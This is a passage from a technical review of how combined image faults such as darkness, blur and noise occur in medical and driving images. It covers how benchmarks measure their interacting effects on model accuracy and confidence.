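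Ali, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *An objective comparison of detection and segmentation algorithms for artefacts*, list these faults together with reflections from smooth tissue, fluid and bubbles. Different faults overlap so often that the researchers allowed several labels for the same place in a frame. In the real colonoscopy videos that *C3VDv2* uses for comparison, reflections covered only about 2% of each frame on average, but they were spread over about 91 separate spots.

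Ali and colleagues cite an earlier source for the claim that these faults can spoil more than 60% of a single frame and nearly 70% of a whole video sequence. *Detection of Image Artifacts Using Improved Cascade Region-Based CNN* repeats the 60% figure as the share of frames that contain faults, which is a different quantity. None of these figures measures the share of frames that are dark, blurred and noisy at once.

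Ultrasound images have a grainy texture called speckle, which arises because echoes from many tiny structures reinforce or cancel each other. A stronger signal doesn't remove speckle. Averaging images from several angles reduces it, but the tissue or the probe can move while those images are being taken. A specimen on a microscope slide stays still, so poor focus, uneven lighting, air bubbles and stains are bigger concerns than motion. A fast scanner can still blur the image by moving the slide during the exposure.

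### Which simulated faults are realistic

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) adapts the ImageNet-C approach to 12 medical datasets. It keeps the five severity levels and applies corruptions one at a time, but uses a different set for each kind of image, based on the literature on that kind's usual faults. All the datasets get JPEG compression and pixelation, and the table below shows the other corruptions.

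| Kind of image | Noise | Blur | Brightness and contrast | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray and abdominal CT | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | Both raised and lowered | Gamma correction, which changes the mid-tones |
| Magnified skin photographs | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Defocus, motion, zoom | Both raised and lowered | Black corners, printed characters |
| Retinal photographs | Gaussian, speckle | Defocus, motion | Both lowered only | None |
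| Retinal cross-sections made with light (OCT) | Speckle | Defocus, motion | Contrast lowered | None |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle | Motion | Brightness raised and lowered, contrast lowered | None |
| Tissue slides and blood cells | None | Defocus, motion | Both raised and lowered, colour saturation changed | Stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Fast tissue microscopy | Impulse | Gaussian | Both raised and lowered | None |

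The degradations in the retinal row fit the physics well. A weak flash, a small pupil or a cataract makes the image darker and lowers its contrast, and the row also includes noise and poor focus, which could plausibly accompany these changes. A tester could therefore build a realistic compound degradation from that row.

The X-ray and CT row has no motion blur, although breathing and other movement are among the main causes of poor chest scans. The benchmark has no MRI or endoscopy datasets, so it doesn't cover ghosting or glare from an endoscope's lamp. Di Salvo and colleagues also used the corruptions to train more robust models, again applying them one at a time, and mention combining several as a possible extension.

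*MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that process both medical images and text, fills some of these gaps by including MRI ghosting and low-dose CT noise. But it has 2,820 cases of ordinary motion blur, which it treats as suitable for every kind of image, and only 352 of MRI ghosting. On an MRI scan, ordinary motion blur looks more like the effect of moving a finished photograph than of a patient moving during the scan.

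### Where the likeness to a road camera fails

Noise behaves differently in each kind of image. In a photograph or X-ray, shot noise grows with the square root of the signal. In MRI, noise comes mainly from the patient's body and the receiving equipment, so its strength hardly depends on how bright the tissue is. Most MRI images show only the size of the signal, not its sign, so negative errors become positive and dark areas look slightly too bright. In CT, reconstruction spreads an error in one measurement along the beam's whole path, so adding independent errors to each pixel imitates CT noise poorly.

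An underexposed digital X-ray looks grainy but not dark, because the software finds the useful range of values after the exposure and rescales it to a standard brightness. Combining strong darkening with shot noise is realistic for a night street or a poorly lit retina, but it is a poor imitation of a chest X-ray taken at too low a dose. The brightness changes in MedMNIST-C are more useful for testing differences in how hospitals process and display X-rays.

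Another difference is that staff can check a medical image and retake it. Bantas, Sweeney and Mdletshe (2023), in *Digital radiography reject analysis*, found that two radiology departments in New Zealand rejected 7.86% and 5.91% of their digital X-rays. *Reject Analysis in Digital Radiography and Computed Tomography* gives rejection rates of 8.3% for X-rays and 2.5% for CT at a Belgian department. These figures include images rejected for faults such as bad positioning, so they don't measure how many were noisy or blurred.

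*AAPM task group report 305*, a guide to analysing rejected X-rays, describes them as images that never reach the radiologist. A dataset built from images that radiologists have read will therefore contain fewer poor images than the equipment produced. A medical image can be repeated, whereas a car can't drive the same stretch of road again to get a better frame. But repeating an image takes time, sometimes exposes the patient to more radiation, and may not help if the patient still can't avoid moving.

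### Patients whose images have several faults

Age and illness make movement more likely. In the Danish stroke study, Krag and colleagues found motion artefacts in 7.4% of patients' scans. Each extra decade of age multiplied the odds by about 1.6, and weakness or paralysis of a limb multiplied them by 2.4. The 7.4% counts only scans in which both readers saw movement. Individual readers reported it in 11% to 25% of scans, so any such figure depends heavily on who reads the scans and how strictly.

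Young children also move a lot. In the fast brain scans of children under six, pronounced motion artefacts affected 56% of examinations in the first year of life, 42% at ages one to three and 21% at ages four to six.

For a chest scan, the patient usually has to breathe in and hold that breath. *Deploying Clinical Process Improvement Strategies to Reduce Motion Artifacts* describes an audit of 826 chest CT scans, in which 35% had breathing motion or showed the patient breathing out (60% among inpatients and 24% among outpatients). Very ill or sedated patients often can't follow breathing instructions or lie in the best position, and in the COVID-19 study both problems could also add noise. Lung disease can have a similar effect. In *The Influence of Long-Term Medications and Patient Conditions on CT Image Quality*, patients with COPD, a chronic disease that obstructs breathing, had both breathing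 motion and faint blood vessels, a combination that made the vessels harder to see.

A large body can cause both noise and motion artefacts in a CT image. *Obese patient imaging*, a study of newer detectors that count individual photons, reports that even a scanner's highest dose has often been too low for good abdominal images of obese patients. *Methodological standards for body composition assessment* lists noise, streaks from a shortage of photons, and motion artefacts among the problems of CT in people with obesity. Slower scanner rotation and difficulty holding the breath are likely reasons for the motion artefacts.

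MRI data show a similar pattern, although a large body doesn't block the signal in MRI as it does with X-rays. Teo, Saffari and colleagues (2024) found in *Comparison of MRI head motion indicators in 40,969 subjects* that a body mass index ten points higher was associated with 51% more head movement. Because this is a correlation among mostly middle-aged volunteers, it doesn't show that body weight itself causes the movement.

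Cataract is one of the most important conditions affecting retinal photographs. In Hunfeld and colleagues' study, the software could not analyse the images of 61% of the 18 patients with a documented cataract in the right eye and 60% of the 20 with one in the left. These groups are small, so the percentages are rough. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* reports that one doctor could not grade 412 (29.4%) of the eyes photographed with a handheld camera without pupil-widening drops, and 285 of these had a clouded lens. Many eyes with good images may have had some clouding too, so this count alone doesn't show how much cataract raises the risk of an ungradable image.

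Older people have smaller pupils and are more likely to have cataracts. In *Distribution of Pupil Size and Associated Factors*, a study of more than 18,000 eyes in Germany, pupils narrowed by about 0.02 mm per year of age, or 0.8 mm over 40 years. Diabetes was associated with a further small reduction. The patients who most need screening for diabetic eye disease can therefore have both a small pupil and a cloudy lens. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, based on a large British health study, reports that people with an ungradable retinal image were older, lived in more deprived areas and had more medical conditions.

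### Audits that count coinciding faults

Retinal photography provides the closest thing to a direct count of how often these faults occur together. In *MSHF* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), three ophthalmologists made separate judgements of the lighting, sharpness and contrast of 1,302 images. Among 52 images from patients with glaucoma, 45 had poor lighting, 48 were blurred and 42 had low contrast. Only seven had good lighting, so at least 41 of the 48 blurred images were also badly lit. By the same reasoning, at least 31 images had all three faults.

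Each fault was so common in the glaucoma group that about 42 images would have had both bad lighting and blur even if the two were independent. This overlap therefore doesn't prove that they are connected within that group. The comparison with healthy eyes is more informative. Of 26 images of healthy eyes from the same model of camera, two had poor lighting and none was blurred. Jin and colleagues suggest that the glaucoma patients tended to be old and that doctors could not widen their pupils because of the pressure in their eyes.

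Image quality depends on the camera as well as the patient. The dataset includes 302 images of healthy volunteers taken with a portable camera, and at least 87 of these were both badly lit and blurred.

Lighting and focus problems overlap much less in images from other retinal cameras. *Image quality comparison of AirDoc portable retina camera versus eyer* reports lighting problems in 75.2% of the images from one portable camera, the Eyer, but focus problems in only 7.2%, so at least 68% were badly lit but in focus. For the AirDoc camera, the figures were 40.7% and 20.4%, so at least about half of the badly lit images were in focus.

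Many audits report each fault separately or rank the causes, so they don't show how often faults occur together. *An audit of the adequacy of contrast enhancement in CT pulmonary angiograms*, for example, cites earlier work in which movement was the most common reason for an inconclusive scan of the lung arteries, followed by too little contrast agent in the blood. This ranking doesn't show how many scans had both problems. *COph100* (2025), a set of 325 retinal images from infants, includes 213 with an obstructed view and 100 with blur. Some had both, but these totals alone don't show how many.

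Jin and colleagues published the scores for every image, so anyone could replace the minimum figures above with exact counts in a few minutes. Their labels don't include noise, so someone would have to grade the images again to count those that are dark, blurred and noisy at once.

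## How a model's errors grow when degradations combine

Knowing how often darkness, blur and noise coincide doesn't tell anyone how badly a model does when they do. If darkness alone costs a model 10 points of accuracy and blur alone costs it 15, the loss on images with both could be about 25 points, far more than that, or barely more than 15. The interaction distinguishes these cases:

Interaction = loss under A and B together − loss under A − loss under B

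Each loss is the model's score on clean images minus its score on the degraded copies. In an invented example, a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly, 80% of darkened ones and 75% of blurred ones, so the separate losses are 10 and 15 points. If it classifies 50% correctly when the images are both dark and blurred, the joint loss is 40 points, and the interaction is +15 because the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 15 points. At 65% the interaction would be zero, and at 72% it would be −7.

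A positive interaction can arise when a model has two kinds of evidence for an object, such as its outline and its texture, and each fault removes one of them. A negative interaction can arise when both faults remove the same evidence, as when blur has already erased the texture that noise would hide. Even when the interaction is negative, the model can still score worse under both faults than under either alone, as it does in the example, where its combined score is 72%.

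With three faults, a full test needs eight versions of the image set: one clean, three with a single fault, three with a pair and one with all three. Subtracting only the three separate losses from the joint loss gives a single figure that combines the interactions within pairs with any further interaction among all three faults.

### Chance level, ratios and sample size

A model that guesses among four answers gets about 25% right, which limits how large the joint loss can be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model scores 90% on clean images, 50% on dark ones and 45% on blurred ones. The separate losses add up to 85 points, which would leave a score of 5%. But even if the two faults together destroy all the information, the model can guess and score about 25%, a loss of 65 points. The interaction is then −20 points, which makes the faults appear to partly cancel out.

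This happens in real tests too. *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that accept images on questions about distances, directions and sizes in simulated views of real rooms. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 49.1 out of 100 on clean images, 36.1 in low light, 40.1 with motion blur and 41.3 at low resolution. With all three faults it scored 31.5, slightly less than the 33.5 it scored without any image. The separate losses add up to 29.8 points, but the clean score is only 15.6 points above the score without an image. An interaction calculated from these figures would therefore be strongly negative, however the faults affected each other. The figures also don't give a true interaction, because the mixture used one fault at full strength and milder versions of the others.

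The sign of the interaction can also depend on whether the tester subtracts scores or divides them. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean images, 60% with either fault and 35% with both. Each fault alone loses 30 points and the two together lose 55, which is 5 less than the sum of the separate losses, so the interaction is −5. By division, each fault leaves two thirds of the correct answers, so the expected score with both is two thirds of two thirds of 90%, or 40%. The model scored only 35%, so the combination is worse than expected. Both calculations are valid, but a paper that reports only one should also give the four scores so that readers can do the other.

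Measuring an interaction also takes more images than measuring a single loss, because an interaction is calculated from four scores, each with its own random error. With 100 images per condition and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of 5 points. If those errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 10 points, which is enough to hide most of the effects in these examples. Using the same images in all four conditions usually reduces this error.

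### Why the order of corruptions matters

In a camera, motion blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. A test that adds the noise first is too easy, because the blur then smooths out much of the noise. For example, a blur that averages 9 pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 0.08 to about 0.027, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

Darkening has a similar effect, because multiplying the pixel values by 0.3 after adding noise also multiplies the noise by 0.3. The table below shows the results of applying the same three corruptions in different orders to a uniform grey patch with a brightness of 0.5. It ignores the few values that would fall below black.

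| Order | Final brightness | Final noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, darken, add noise | 0.15 | 0.080 | 1.9 |
| Darken, add noise, blur | 0.15 | 0.027 | 5.6 |
| Blur, add noise, darken | 0.15 | 0.024 | 6.3 |
| Add noise, blur, darken | 0.15 | 0.008 | 18.8 |

The first order most closely matches what happens in a night camera. The last order gives an image with a signal-to-noise ratio ten times as high, although a paper could describe both as "low light, blur and noise at the same severity".

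Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, count the same corruptions applied in a different order as a separate test. Their six corruptions therefore give 30 ordered pairs rather than 15, and all six together can be applied in 720 orders. They note that changing the order can change what the image represents physically. Shrinking a picture and then blurring it represents a distant object seen through poor optics, whereas blurring it first represents an object that is itself blurry.

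Even when both degradations are noise, the result can depend on the order in which they are applied. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant, 2022) applies Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, in both orders. When the salt-and-pepper noise comes second, it erases the Gaussian noise in every pixel it replaces.

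### What may go wrong inside the network

The early layers of an image network apply small filters that respond to edges, colours and textures. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Blur weakens the early responses by removing fine detail, while noise adds false detail. *DeepCorrect* (2017) describes blur and noise as "conflicting" distortions. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), the effect of noise was more evident in the first layer of filters.

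In *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017) measured the loss of detail in a small network. They calculated how much edge sharpness varied across the responses of its last filter layer, and treated a higher value as a sign of more edge and texture information. The value fell when they blurred the images. It returned to about its original level after further training on blurred images, so the network had learned to extract some of the remaining detail. They made this measurement for motion blur and defocus separately, not for a mixture.

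Blur and noise could reinforce each other. Suppose brightness rises by 0.2 between two neighbouring pixels at the edge of an object, and each pixel has noise of 0.08. The difference between the two pixels then has noise of about 0.11, so the edge is nearly twice as strong as the noise. If blur spreads the same rise evenly over five steps, each step is only 0.04, about a third of the noise. A filter that compares neighbouring pixels might find the edge with blur or noise alone but miss it with both. A network that has a filter averaging over a larger area would do better.

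No filter can recover all of the performance lost to degraded images. People who answered the SpaceDG questions scored 80.4 on clean images and 51.7 in low light, which suggests that the dark images lacked much of the necessary information. Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on the task. It scored 59.2 in low light when this training included degraded images and 58.3 when it included only clean ones. Training on degraded images therefore made little difference in low light, though both versions did far better than the original model because they had learned the task.

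Another proposed cause is that degradations change the size of the network's internal signals. Many networks use batch normalization, which subtracts an average from each filter's response and divides the result by a standard deviation. In a deployed network, both numbers normally come from the training images. Suppose a filter's responses averaged 2.0 in training, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If darkness halves the responses, their average falls to 1.0, which normalization turns into (1.0 − 2.0) / 0.5 = −2. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so most of this filter's information would be lost.

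*COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, credits batch normalization with protecting models against changes in brightness and contrast. The models it tested kept about 97% of their clean-image score under fog, while Gaussian noise lowered one model's score from 0.734 to 0.566. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation by removing the normalization. The averages that batch normalization stores during training don't adapt to a dark image, so training on varied lighting is at least as plausible a reason for the small losses in score.

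Shifts also occur deeper in a network. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, in which stronger corruption made the internal descriptions of different images more alike, whether or not the images belonged to the same class. If two faults both have this effect, the classes could become hard to separate sooner than either fault alone would suggest. Blur and noise might also push some signals in opposite directions, so that their averages look normal while their content is wrong. The cited work doesn't establish either effect for combined degradations.

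Training against one fault can also make a network worse at handling another. *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017) further trained one copy of a network on noisy images and another on blurred ones. Each copy specialised in its own fault and didn't generalise to the other. This may be because noise training favours filters that average neighbouring pixels, while blur training favours filters that amplify small differences between them. On an image with both faults, averaging would soften the edges further, and amplifying would strengthen the noise.

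Models trained on particular corruptions do not always specialise in them, however. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that well-tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise generalised "surprisingly well" to other corruptions. It easily matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, though that benchmark applies its corruptions one at a time.

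None of these explanations is settled, even for single degradations. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists theories based on a network's preference for texture over shape, coarse and fine image detail, and the thickness of the boundaries between the network's classes. It notes that several assumptions about such preferences fail in large-scale tests.

### Experiments that train on single faults and test on combinations

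Mason and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether robustness to single corruptions carries over to combinations. They trained networks on clean images and on copies with one of six corruptions: altered contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations not used in training: 30 pairs, 40 triples, and 30 each of four, five and six corruptions. The images showed handwritten characters in 47 classes, everyday objects in 10 classes or the faces of 388 people.

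The networks did nearly as well on single corruptions as a network trained and tested on clean images. They did far better than chance on pairs but never matched that network, and they rarely beat chance on combinations of five or six. Mason and colleagues don't calculate interactions, but each corruption alone caused almost no loss, so nearly all of the loss on a pair was interaction. Some pairs, such as inversion with rotation, destroy no information, so the losses on those pairs must have occurred because the networks could not combine what they had learned.

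One example neuron behaved similarly. Its normalised activity on its preferred class was 1.000 for clean images, 0.998 with altered contrast, 0.955 with blur and 0.638 with both. The separate drops add up to 0.047, while the drop with both was 0.362. This is only one neuron, but across the networks, accuracy on combinations was higher when neurons responded to a combination much as they did to one of its components.

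Mason and colleagues also compared ordinary training with two other methods. One rewarded the network for representing all versions of an image alike, and it helped only slightly. The other added a separate module to undo each corruption, and it did best in almost every comparison. However, its results varied a lot when they repeated the training with different random starting values. The study also reports one of three training runs, chosen to be the most instructive. The tester had to specify which corruptions were present, and a car's camera doesn't supply that information, so the modules are more useful as evidence of what networks fail to learn than as a ready solution.

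Developers who can simulate a combination of degradations can train on it. Zhou, Song and Cheung applied motion blur, defocus and weak Gaussian noise together to ImageNet photographs, which raised AlexNet's error rate from 42.9% to 53.1%. Further training of its first three layers on images degraded in the same way reversed about half of that increase, lowering the error rate to 47.7%, and left the error rate on clean images unchanged. They don't report the effect of each degradation separately on ImageNet, so how the degradations interact there is unknown.

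Dai and Berleant report more mixed results from training on pairs of corruptions. They trained classifiers on 500 small photographs at a time, with no corruption, one corruption or two, and tested each classifier on 69 versions of the images. Training on corrupted images raised AlexNet's average accuracy. It made ResNet-50's results more consistent across the versions but lowered its average accuracy.

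The SpaceDG results are more recent but harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 37.0 across six mixtures before further training and 62.4 after training that included single degradations. On the mixture of low light, motion blur and low resolution, the trained version scored 55.8, only 3.4 points below its score in low light alone. Some of the improvement from training must come from learning the task, because training on clean images alone worked nearly as well for single degradations. Zhou and colleagues don't report how the version trained only on clean images scored on the mixtures, which would have separated the effect of learning the task from that of learning to handle degradations.

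### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

A wrong answer does less harm if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, because a car can then slow down or a clinic can ask a doctor to look at the image. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 give the top class a probability of 96%. If darkness halves every score, this falls to 79%, as it should. But if noise resembles the texture of another class and gives that class the score of 5 instead, the model is 96% confident in a wrong answer.

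Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked three language models that accept images (GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) to answer questions about images and state their certainty from 0 to 100%. They degraded the images with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severity levels, but never combined these degradations. As severity rose, accuracy fell faster than confidence. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. At noise level 2 it answered, with the same confidence, that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

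Refusing to answer helped in some cases. GPT-4 Vision refused most often on the harder questions, and its stated confidence was closest to its actual accuracy. The models were more likely to refuse blurred images than noisy ones, and sometimes described noisy images as pointillist paintings. The two main tests used only 36 and 29 images, and all three models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern.

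*VL-Calibration* (2026) suggests a reason for such overconfidence. Most of the confident wrong answers it reviewed involved visual details that the model had misperceived or invented. If the model makes an error while processing the image, its later reasoning can be consistent and still lead to a confident mistake.

Ferdous (2026) tested darkness and noise together in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*. Two small models were given 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. The strongest low-light setting reduced brightness to 15% and added Gaussian noise. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, got 99% of the clean images right but only 22% at this setting, about what guessing would achieve. Its average stated confidence was still 87%. The study doesn't test darkness and this noise separately, so it can't measure their interaction, and it doesn't combine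 either with motion blur.

Ferdous also measured the model's internal confidence, the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. Each kind of confidence was scored by how often it was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Under the strongest motion blur, internal confidence scored 0.96 and stated confidence 0.57. In the strongest low light, internal confidence scored 0.62, with an interval that included 0.5. Its score of 0.92 on clean images is very uncertain because the model got only one of those 100 images wrong.

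A second paper by the same author, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), casts doubt on the size of the collapse. It reports 60% accuracy, not 22%, for the same model with the same kind of images and the same low-light setting. The gap is too large to be explained by which 100 photographs were sampled. The prompts and scoring rules differ somewhat, but it isn't clear that those differences could explain the gap either.

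The second paper also tests a larger model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, stored at reduced precision to save memory. The larger model got 80% right in the strongest low light. Its stated confidence was still almost useless for finding errors in the dark, scoring between 0.51 and 0.56, but its internal confidence was much better. Ferdous set a threshold at which the model would answer 90% of the clean images and decline the rest. At the same threshold in the strongest low light, it answered 39% of the images and got all of them right. With only 39 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%.

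## Measured losses in driving perception

To calculate the interaction between two faults, a tester needs the driving model's scores on clean images, on images with each fault alone, and on images with both. Most driving benchmarks apply one fault at a time, so they lack the last score. In 2021, Muşat and colleagues reported all four scores for real street photographs. At first sight, raindrops on the lens seem to reduce performance far more at night than by day.

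### Raindrops on the lens at night

Muşat and colleagues wanted bad-weather training images without having to collect and label them. They trained three networks to convert images from Cityscapes, a set of labelled street scenes in overcast daylight, to night, wet or snowy versions. A fourth network learned to add raindrops from pairs of images with and without real drops on a transparent pane. They applied it to the overcast, night, wet and snowy versions, for a total of seven synthetic conditions. The cars and pedestrians stay in the same places, so the original labels still apply.

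They then tested Mask R-CNN, a network that detects objects and traces their outlines, on real photographs from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. The table shows the AP of three versions. The first was trained only on overcast scenes, the second was trained further on the synthetic weather that matches the test, and the third was trained further on all seven weathers.

| Real test images | Number of images | Overcast training only | Plus matching weather | Plus all seven weathers |
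|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 100 | 29.22 | – | Not reported |
| Droplets | 37 | 26.00 | 21.03 | 31.46 |
| Night | 46 | 20.60 | 26.45 | 26.73 |
| Night with droplets | 14 | 7.75 | 16.86 | 26.27 |
| Wet | 70 | 22.09 | 25.12 | 35.13 |
| Wet with droplets | 68 | 17.57 | 17.10 | 23.98 |
| Snow | 63 | 24.95 | 25.07 | 36.59 |
| Snow with droplets | 12 | 39.38 | 8.77 | 36.33 |

For the version trained only on overcast data, droplets alone lower AP by 3.2 points and night alone lowers it by 8.6, for a total of 11.8. Night with droplets lowers AP by 21.5 points, so the interaction is about 9.6 points. The same calculation gives 1.3 points for wet roads with droplets. Using ratios of scores instead of differences leads to the same conclusion about night, since the expected AP for night with droplets is 18.3 and the measured AP is 7.75.

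An interaction at night is plausible because a drop can spread a headlamp's glare across the image, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

### How much fourteen images can show

Only 14 photographs show droplets at night, and Muşat and colleagues advise caution with this group. The eight groups also contain different scenes. If the 14 photographs show more distant or more crowded traffic than the others, AP falls for reasons unrelated to light or rain.

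The snow results show how large such an error can be. With droplets, AP on snow is 39.38, which is 10 points higher than on overcast scenes without any fault. The formula gives an interaction of −17.7 points, which would mean that droplets and snow together improve detection. That is implausible, and the group has only 12 images. If the choice of scenes can produce a false interaction of nearly 18 points there, it could also produce one of 9.6 points in a group of 14.

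Wet roads are another possible explanation. Drops on a lens at night usually come from rain, so the roads in those 14 photographs may also have been wet. If they were, the 21.5-point loss should be compared with the sum of the losses for night (8.6 points) and for wet roads with droplets (11.7 points). That sum is 20.3 points, which leaves 1.2 points unexplained.

The small interaction for wet roads isn't reliable either, although that group has 68 images. It is +1.3 points for the main AP score, which averages over several overlap thresholds, but −1.8 at a threshold of 0.5 and −5.3 at 0.75. The interaction for night with droplets is positive at both thresholds (+6.7 and +10.8 points), but those scores come from the same 14 photographs, so their agreement doesn't make up for the small sample.

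A better test would compare images of the same streets by day and at night, with and without drops on the lens, using a few hundred images of each kind.

### Real night images in larger numbers

*ACDC* has far more real images, including 1,006 taken at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow. The task is semantic segmentation, or assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, calculated as for a detector's boxes and averaged over the classes.

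All five tested models that had trained only on Cityscapes scored lowest at night. One of them, DeepLabv3+, scored 50.0 in rain, 45.7 in fog, 42.0 in snow and 25.0 at night. HRNet scores 80.4 on Cityscapes but scored only 20.6 at night, while the older DeepLabv2 scored 30.1. A high score on clear daytime images therefore did not predict which model would do best at night. Part of each drop comes from the change of dataset, since the ACDC images were taken with a different camera and were all recorded in Switzerland.

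A real night photograph is usually noisy as well as dark, and anything moving may be blurred. The night score therefore reflects their combined effect and can't be divided into separate losses for darkness, noise and blur. The dataset also can't be used to measure what rain adds to darkness. It has no rainy nights, because the researchers made each recording under only one of the four conditions to keep them distinct. At night they mounted the camera outside the windscreen, which also rules out smears and reflections from the glass.

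Some of the loss at night occurs because the image lacks the necessary information. Annotators could consult a clear daytime photograph of the same place and the surrounding video, so they could label areas that nobody could identify from the night frame alone. *ACDC* has a score that rewards a model for low confidence in those areas. A version of DeepLabv3+ trained on night images scored 59.2 at night with confidence set to full everywhere. Perfect identification of the unreadable areas would have raised the score to 67.1, a larger gain than in any other condition. The model's own confidence estimates gave 59.1, so they didn't help find those areas.

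### Training on many weathers

Further training on all seven types of synthetic weather raised Mask R-CNN's AP on night with droplets from 7.75 to 26.27, almost the same as its new score for night alone. The scores for night with droplets come from the same 14 photographs, but Muşat and colleagues also found gains on larger groups of images in DAWN, a dataset of harsh weather. AP there rose from 10.39 to 21.20 on 200 images of wet roads with droplets, and from 9.27 to 16.55 on 204 images of snow with droplets.

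The retrained model also improved on ordinary overcast Cityscapes scenes, from 31.83 to 35.18, so better handling of weather doesn't explain all of the gains. More varied images may help in general, and so may any additional training. A control model given the same amount of extra training on overcast scenes would have separated these two effects, but the study doesn't report one.

The gains also vary between datasets. On night images from Mapillary, another collection of street photographs, training on all seven weather conditions raised AP by only 0.7 points, from 10.40 to 11.14, compared with 6.1 points on BDD100K. The retrained model did better on wet roads both with and without droplets, but the gap between those two conditions widened from 4.5 to 11.2 points.

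Training on only the matching weather helped at night and on wet roads, made little difference on snow, and lowered the score for droplets in daylight by 5 points. Muşat and colleagues suggest that some synthetic weathers don't look enough like the real ones. They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Compared with the BDD100K images, synthetic night had an FID of 87 and synthetic snow with droplets had 227. A model trained on a single unrealistic weather may learn its peculiarities, which is harder to do with a mixture of seven.

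*ACDC* compares the two approaches using real training images. HRNet scored 2 to 6 points higher in each condition when trained on all four conditions than when trained only on the one being tested. The gains were smaller for other models, and in two cases the score fell slightly. The mixed training set was also four times as large, with 1,600 images instead of 400, so variety may not be the only reason for the improvement. Adding Cityscapes to the mixture barely reduced accuracy, with HRNet scoring 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on the four adverse conditions together.

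One result from ACDC is a reason for caution about such gains. DeepLabv3+ trained on the rain images, all taken by day, scored 46.0 at night, compared with 25.0 after training on Cityscapes. It can't have learned about darkness from daytime rain, so most of the 21-point gain probably came from training on the same camera and similar Swiss roads, although the model may also have learned from the rain images to cope with low contrast. Training on night images gave by far the best night score, 59.2.

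### From single faults to nine at once

Muşat and colleagues already included night with droplets in their training mixture, so their results can't show whether training on separate faults prepares a model for combinations. Shen, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, using models that predict a steering angle from one front-camera image.

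The study altered images in nine ways: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to the red, green and blue channels and to hue, saturation and brightness. Each altered training image had only one of these changes. In each round of training, the method selected the strength of each type of change that most reduced the model's performance, then trained the model on images altered at those strengths together with the clean ones. The combined test images had all nine changes at once, at various strengths.

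The score is the share of predictions within a set distance of the correct angle, averaged over six distances from 1.5 to 75 degrees. A model trained this way scored 88.4% on single changes and 74.6% on the combinations, so some robustness carried over despite a loss of 13.7 points. The loss does not by itself show an interaction, because nine faults would do more damage than one even if their effects only added up.

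How much of the improvement on single changes carries over to combinations also depends on the network. On one dataset, the method improved a network designed by NVIDIA by an average of 13.5% on single changes and 18.0% on combinations, compared with ordinary training. A Comma.ai network improved by 15.7% on single changes but only 0.7% on combinations. A developer who tested only single changes would have concluded that the method worked slightly better for the Comma.ai network.

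Shen and colleagues also compared how sensitive steering is to each change, using FID to put different changes on a common scale. Steering was most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise. That may be specific to steering, which depends mainly on the large shapes of the road and its edges, whereas finding a distant pedestrian requires much finer detail. The combinations are also somewhat arbitrary, since no camera fault shifts all the colour channels independently while blurring the image.

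### What darkness, blur and noise cost separately

Larger benchmarks test darkness and blur separately. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboBEV, which tests 33 models that combine views from several cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. It applies eight camera corruptions at three severity levels to nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras per car. The main task is to locate objects in three dimensions. The score, NDS, combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

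In MapBench, Hao and colleagues use the same eight camera corruptions, settings and dataset. The 31 models and model variants they test draw lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings, and the score is an average precision for these lines. The table shows how much of its clean score each model keeps, averaged over the three levels.

| Benchmark | Model | Clean score (0–100) | Kept in darkness | Kept with motion blur |
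|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBEV | DETR3D | 42.2 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| RoboBEV | SOLOFusion (long) | 48.5 | 58.0% | 71.3% |
| RoboBEV | Sparse4D | 54.4 | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| RoboBEV | BEVerse (smaller version) | 46.7 | 12.7% | 56.7% |
| MapBench | HIMap | 65.5 | 62.0% | 64.9% |
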